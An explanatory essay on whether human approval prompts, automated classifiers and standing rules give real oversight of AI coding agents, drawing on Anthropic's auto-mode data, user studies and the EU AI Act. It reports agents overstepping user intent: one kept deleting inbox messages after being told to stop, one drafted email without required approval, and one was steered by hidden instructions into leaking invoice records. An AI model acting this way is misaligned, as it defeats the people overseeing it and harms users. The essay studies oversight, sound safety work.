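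Comparing catch rates leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every request would catch every dangerous one. In earlier tests, Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff, and the company treated those blocks as false alarms. If that rate applied alongside the 89% catch rate, then out of 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, the classifier would stop 89 dangerous requests and about 400 safe ones. More than four-fifths of its blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually finds another way to continue, but it would be a serious problem if every block ended the session.

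The classifier also does worse when the danger is less obvious. In the earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the risk but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

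Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic checkers in three products on requests that were often vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that only the user's own files should go. The checkers refused these shares of the actions that the agents proposed:

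| Product | Refused when the action was out of scope | Refused when the action was authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and two of the checkers refused authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones. These automatic approvals were also close to nominal by the definition above. The samples were small, with 24 to 84 out-of-scope actions per product.

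The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions. A person who made the original request would already know whose files they meant, so they could catch this kind of mistake where a classifier could not, provided they read the approval request.

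### When people expect danger

Human reviewers have done much better in other tests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

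The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only about 6% of the requested ones, so their approvals were a substantial check. The refusal rate for unrequested actions rises to about 68% if we exclude one fairly harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved.

People also did well in a browser game made by Scale X, in which players decide what a coding agent may do. *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls* (Ganglani, 2026) summarises about 409,000 decisions from the game. Players missed about a third of all threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands.

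| Who reviewed the requests | How many requests were bad | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's participants who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Players of Scale X's game | About a third | About two-thirds |

The players caught about 88% of obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of "clearly dangerous" ones. The two sets of commands may have differed, and people who choose to play such a game may be unusually interested in security. But the players also knew they were looking for threats and saw one every few commands, while the testers were trying to write code and saw only one. As Ganglani points out, people who rarely see a threat learn that approving is almost always right.

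A person's attention matters as well as the number of approvals. A person can probably recognise most obviously destructive commands when looking for them, but still approve one in the middle of other work.

### Habituation and complacency

Researchers had studied both parts of this problem, habituation and complacency, long before coding agents existed. Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps recurring, such as a warning. Complacency means failing to monitor a machine closely, often because it has been reliable.

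Browser warnings are a well-known case of the first. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt of 25.4 million browser warnings, in which Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings that a website's connection might not be secure. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review in *Frontiers in Psychology*, which found that attention to warnings declines after only two or three exposures.

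The 70.2% figure has the same weakness as Anthropic's 97%, because it is also an approval rate and many of the websites may have been safe. Still, Chrome users stopped at about 30% of warnings, while Claude Code users refuse only 3% of prompts. One likely reason is that a browser warns people only when something looks wrong, whereas a coding agent in manual mode also asks about routine commands.

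Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on complacency found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as programmers using coding agents usually are. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues connect this research with an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in. A programmer who has watched the agent repair 40 tests correctly has good reason to trust the next repair. But they know less about the current code than if they had written it, which makes a bad repair harder to spot.

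Sending fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but it would probably reduce complacency less, because a programmer who sees few problems may still assume the agent is right.

### What developers report

Surveys suggest that careful and careless approval are both common. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. About 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

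About 77% also said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, a high approval rate could reflect sensible priorities. Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that they do, because most testers approved a command that should have attracted this extra attention. People may also overestimate how carefully they read.

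Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A programmer who has clicked "allow" 20 times may want the agent to stop asking, or may just be tired or in a hurry. A system that learned from those clicks could turn approvals given out of fatigue or haste into permanent permission.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked about seven types of action, including reading secret files, accessing the internet and running destructive commands. About 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

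Reviewing an agent's code is different from reviewing its actions. A programmer may study every line of a fix to auth.ts but barely look at the command the agent used to test it. If that command uploaded a password file, the finished code would contain no sign of it.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely, so the most independent agents may get the least scrutiny. These findings are correlations in self-reported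 data, and the survey did not measure how often developers caught bad requests.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or having weaknesses that could let them do so. A failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether people recovered from the harm, 40% involved permanent loss.

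In the 80 cases, users typically had not approved the individual action, because they had told the agent to stop asking. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts. The other 31 cases are unrelated to how many requests a person has answered. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether the script installs a program or deletes a folder. Even a careful programmer can't tell which it will do without opening the script, so the first approval can fail as a check too.

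Public reports can't show how common these failures are. People rarely write about the dangerous command that they noticed and refused.

### Can more requests make an agent less safe?

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about everything could be worse than asking only about the riskiest actions. For a dangerous action to be stopped in this way, the harness has to send it to the reviewer and the reviewer has to refuse it:

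$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{sent}) \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{sent})$$

Suppose the coding agent makes 100 requests, one of them dangerous. The harness sends a reviewer only the 20 that look riskiest, and there is a 90% chance that the dangerous one is among them. If a fresh reviewer refuses it 60% of the time, the chance of stopping it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. If the harness sends all 100, the dangerous request is certain to reach the reviewer, but a tired reviewer might refuse it only 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how sending more requests for review could reduce the chance of stopping the dangerous one.

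Turan simulated this trade-off. A program gave each of the 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, let those below a threshold go ahead and sent the rest to an imaginary reviewer. After $\ell$ requests, the reviewer's reliability was

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before getting tired. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

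| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending about two-thirds to three-quarters of them. A reviewer with a larger capacity could safely review more.

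This is a simulation with no human participants. Turan chose the fatigue formula and says the result follows directly from it. Turan also labelled about two-thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Unlike the classifier in auto mode, the program couldn't block anything itself, so only the reviewer could stop dangerous actions.

After 50 prompts, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers was about 30% of their early rate. At the 50th request, Turan's formula gives 50% of the starting rate with a capacity of 25, and 20% with a capacity of 10, so this rough comparison makes the assumed decline plausible. The assumed starting point is implausible, because Turan's reviewer begins by catching everything, while Anthropic's testers began at about 17%.

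In Yan's experiment, slightly reducing the number of approval requests did not help participants refuse more unrequested actions. In one group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions automatically and sent the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participants. They refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire someone who has nothing else to do. Anthropic's data suggest that when people are also writing code, their approvals are a weak check from the start and almost no check after about 50.

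## What must an approval contain to count as oversight?

An approval can fail as a check for reasons other than fatigue. A rested programmer who reads every request may still approve something harmful, either because the request leaves out important information or because refusing would have changed nothing. Several researchers have tried to specify what else a person needs to oversee a machine.

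### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have:

- causal power: they can change what the system does or the effects it has;
- epistemic access: they know enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and how to prevent it;
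- self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires them to be able to pay attention;
- fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk.

Any of these can be missing while the others are present. Suppose the coding agent asks to publish its repair to the login page. If the harness publishes after ten seconds regardless of the programmer's answer, the programmer has no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". If the request contains only the name of a script, the programmer lacks epistemic access. A programmer answering the sixtieth request of the evening may be too tired to pay attention, and one whose bonus depends on publishing by Friday has a motive to approve.

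Too little time can undermine several of these conditions, although time is not a separate condition. A person with a few seconds to answer a warning may not understand it, or may understand it too late to press the button.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the programmer could not have known what a script would do, the approval log may be evidence that they approved it, but not that they were responsible for the result.

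The conditions can each be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are most useful for finding out why an approval failed, and an employer still has to measure the catch rate to know how often approvals fail.

### Tracking and tracing

A different account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" does not guarantee such control, because the person may just press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

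A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

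The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person need not have been in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot has a duty to check before a flight that the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. The pilot also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so responsibility for a crash may trace back to them instead.

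Approval is not part of either condition. A coding agent that never asked permission could meet the tracking condition if it reliably left alone whatever the programmer had reason to keep, while an agent that asked before every step could fail it. Showing that an agent meets the condition is difficult because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require its responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable. A long record of good behaviour is not enough, since the wolf classifier also had one.

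They also point out that the relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator, and that people can have meaningful control over a system and still use it for bad ends.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring and education. A coding agent that repairs a login page would not normally be one. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

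- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

This doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

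The list covers causal power and knowledge fairly well. It is weaker on attention, because people can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. It doesn't mention motives. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer who expects staff to review 200 decisions an hour can cause automation bias however well the provider designed the screen.

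Companies do not yet have to comply with the obligations for high-risk systems, which will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The amending law that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

Some critics think that rules of this kind can do harm. In a 2022 paper that Sterz and colleagues discuss, Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight and argued that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency adopts an unreliable system on the understanding that a person will catch its mistakes, but there is little evidence that people can do so. Sterz and colleagues also find it ironic that organisations often adopt such systems because human experts make mistakes, and then appoint the same experts to supervise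 the systems.

Green proposes that an organisation should have to show that people can oversee a system before it relies on their oversight. Sterz and colleagues note that the evidence on whether people can do this is mixed, since operators in some studies did find errors and training can help. The mixed evidence supports Green's proposal, because an organisation can't assume that its own staff will do as well as the successful operators. For the coding agent, the company would test its programmers with planted dangerous requests before deciding how much to rely on their approvals.

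### Five forms of approval

A person can give an agent permission in several ways, which differ in what they see and how much they let the agent do.

| Form | What the person sees | What goes ahead as a result | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or tool call | That action | The harm depends on earlier steps that the request doesn't show, or the person has stopped reading |
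| Approving a plan | A short description of the work | Everything the agent does to carry out the plan | The description allows actions that the person never considered |
| Setting a standing rule | A category, such as deleting files | Every matching action until someone changes the rule | The category includes both wanted and unwanted actions |
| Using an automated reviewer | Often nothing unless it blocks an action | Every action that the reviewer allows | The reviewer doesn't know what the person meant, or an attacker deceives it |
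| Keeping only the power to interrupt | A log of the work, if the person is watching | Everything until the person steps in | The harm is complete before anyone notices |

Agent products usually combine different forms of user control. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Of these, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, 16 let users set boundaries such as which folders the agent could open, and 14 let users write policies.

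### "Delete unused cloud storage"

Approving a plan is attractive because one decision replaces dozens. Suppose the login tests now fail because the company's cloud account is full and they have nowhere to save their results. The coding agent proposes to "delete unused cloud storage" and run the tests again, and the programmer approves. Neither has defined "unused". The account contains five folders:

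| Folder | Last opened | Mentioned in the project's code | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| old-logs | 400 days ago | No | None |
| scan-test | Yesterday, by an automatic virus scan | No | None |
| db-backup | 120 days ago | No | Restoring the customer database after a failure |
| tax-2024 | 300 days ago | No | Records that the company has to keep |
| winter-banner | 330 days ago | Yes | Pictures that the website shows every December |

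The programmer wants to delete old-logs and scan-test. If the agent takes "unused" to mean that nothing has opened a folder for 90 days, it will keep scan-test and delete the other four. If it deletes every folder the code doesn't mention, it will keep only winter-banner. If it requires both conditions, which seems more cautious, it will delete old-logs, db-backup and tax-2024. It will delete the backup under all three definitions, because people seldom open a backup until something has gone wrong.

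The programmer had the power to refuse, was paying attention and wanted to avoid harm, but didn't know which folders would be deleted. A second programmer reading the same sentence wouldn't have known either, so adding another approver would not have helped. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, a request to delete all the ".tmp" files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, and a list of forbidden commands can't include that information.

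The agent also fails the tracking condition. The programmer wants to delete a folder because nobody needs it, but the agent responds to the date it was last opened. The two often go together, as snow and wolves did.

More than one person is responsible for the lost backup. The programmer could have asked what "unused" meant. The agent's designers could have made it show its list of folders before deleting anything, and they had more reason than any single user to expect vague plans.

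A better request would include the definition, a list of the folders it selects, and whether anyone could restore them. The harness would then limit the agent to the approved list and ask again if the list changed. The programmer would probably notice db-backup in a list of five folders but not in a list of 4,000. For a long list, the agent could instead block access to the folders for a month before deleting them. Someone who needed the tax records might complain before they were deleted. But nobody would miss the backup unless the database failed that month, so a person who knows about the backups would still have to exclude them.

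### Showing consequences instead of commands

If the programmer had been asked to approve each action, they would have seen a request to delete db-backup. But an individual request can also leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving invoices. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, and the auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

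Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. The simplest prompt had only a short description of the action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected the relevant ones to state the consequence, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice records and would now send it to the auditor. Participants still had to judge for themselves whether this broke the restriction.

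| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the facts lowered unsafe approvals by about 8 more percentage points, but with 20 people per group this could be chance. The 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

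Even with the best prompt, 50 decisions at 33 seconds each would take nearly half an hour, so prompts like this suit a few important actions better than every command. People would probably do worse when unsafe requests were rare. They would also depend on the program that writes the statement, which detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

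### Rules written in advance

Standing rules could spare people from reading most prompts. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, a group of 35 participants set rules before the assistant began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

These participants stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who approved every action stopped 59.6%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

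The rules mostly failed because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most unrequested actions still came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of those 199 actions, or 67%, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Another 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

The total number of actions people stopped, whether by rule or by prompt, fell, so the higher approval rate was not just a statistical illusion. If the "never" rules had only stopped the actions people objected to most, the remaining prompts would have been approved more often, but the total would have stayed the same. The experiment cannot show why this happened. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at first.

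A firmer rule would sometimes have blocked unrequested actions without hindering the task. None of the requested tasks involved reading private information, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". Participants couldn't have known beforehand that the tasks wouldn't require private information, and keeping the decision open was reasonable. But "ask" protects people only if they are prepared to refuse later, and they often weren't. An "ask" rule sent participants 56 unrequested actions that they had said before the task they would never allow, and they approved 24 of them.

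The people who wrote rules felt as much in control as everyone else. So if users say they feel in control, that doesn't show that a company's permission settings work.

Even a good rule can fail, because software has to recognise which actions it covers. When Yan tested a language model at sorting tools into categories, its errors would have made a "never" rule miss 14% of the tools it should have blocked. According to Wang and colleagues, permissions also tend to grow, because each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do and products rarely provide a systematic way to narrow it again.

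*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, and identified three common aims. Twelve tried to reduce the effort of setting permissions, eleven expressed permissions in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforced them predictably, without leaving the decision to an AI model. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

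Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automated decisions that users could barely see or control. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", for example, the agent created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder. Such products change quickly and their internal workings are secret, so these details may be out of date. But a person who chooses "Needs approval" and is never asked has less causal power than the setting suggests.

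### When a classifier approves

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode may well make the agent safer, since it caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But it does not itself count as human oversight under Article 14, which requires oversight by "natural persons". It could still help the person overseeing the agent, for example by picking out the requests that most need attention.

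Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is necessary because a request rarely contains everything the user intends, and no model can recover information that isn't there. In the storage plan, for example, a classifier could not learn from the request "delete unused cloud storage" that the company needs its old backup. They also warn that hidden instructions that deceive an agent may also deceive a model that reviews the agent.

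Their other evidence is now weaker. None of the 21 products in their April count used a model to check each action against the user's request, which they called a sign that developers had found human participation more reliable. Four months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default. The argument about missing information doesn't depend on what companies do, but it also applies to any human reviewer who didn't write the request.

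On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people could keep meaningful control over an agent with an automated reviewer if the whole arrangement responded to their reasons and someone could answer for it. Their oversight would consist of choosing the reviewer, setting its rules, measuring what it misses and switching it off when necessary. Nobody would be overseeing the individual edit to auth.ts, so recording the automated reviewer's decision as a human approval would be misleading.

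If the classifier lets a harmful command through, it is less obvious who is responsible. The programmer never saw the command, so at that moment they lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require for responsibility. They may still be responsible for choosing auto mode if they knew roughly how often it fails and had a real alternative. The case for this is weaker when auto mode is the default, because they may never have chosen it. The company that built the classifier knows its error rate and can change it. An employer decides whether an agent may access the customer database. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can share responsibility, so blaming the company does not necessarily excuse the employer. They caution that moral responsibility does not translate directly into legal liability, which varies between countries and areas of law.

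If none of these people had enough knowledge and control, there would be a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Giving someone an approval button does not close such a gap. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than people who had a meaningful choice. These feelings fit Sterz and colleagues' conditions, though they don't settle who was responsible.

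### Is the power to interrupt enough?

Another view is that being able to intervene matters more than approving each step, and experienced Claude Code users seem to work this way. Article 14's emphasis on overriding and stopping a system also fits this view. Someone who watches the whole run, rather than reading isolated requests, might also see the agent copy the full invoice records and stop it before it asks to send anything.

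Interruption works only if there is time for it. Let $t_n$ be the time a person takes to notice a problem, $t_s$ the time it takes to stop the agent, and $t_h$ the time until the harm becomes permanent. The person can prevent the harm only if

$$t_n + t_s < t_h$$

A programmer who notices a bad edit after five minutes can usually undo it, because the project keeps its earlier versions. But a person who can interrupt the system still can't affect the outcome of a near-instant deletion unless the harness delays it or keeps a copy. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel reversible actions. For irreversible ones, prior approval seems better, as long as there are few enough requests for a person to study each one properly.

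The person overseeing an agent must also be able to stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instructions were only text in the model's input, whereas a harness could have blocked the deletions or ended the run without relying on the model to comply.

Stepping in also requires skill, and Bainbridge's "irony of automation" is most troubling here. An approver is at least asked a question, but someone who relies on interruption has to notice unprompted that something is wrong, then take over work they may not have done themselves for months.

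Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because programmers who delegate their work get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning conclusions. They also start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes the tests. If developers then train the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

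Much of the evidence for this comes from related areas, such as conventional automation and people writing essays with chatbots, and some of it is self-reported. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not demonstrate it. Delegation also probably erodes skills more than oversight does. A programmer who reviews an agent's work but still fixes some bugs by hand may lose very little skill.

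Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and the person must follow a long plan as it unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, especially if agents become easier to follow.

Their remedies are sensible even if the decline is slow. They suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's, review related changes together, take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Employers should not let anyone who benefits from an approval give it. Planted errors can show when a reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such tests to monitor their staff. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to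 stop them relying too much on AI, so companies that sell agents may be reluctant to build these measures in.
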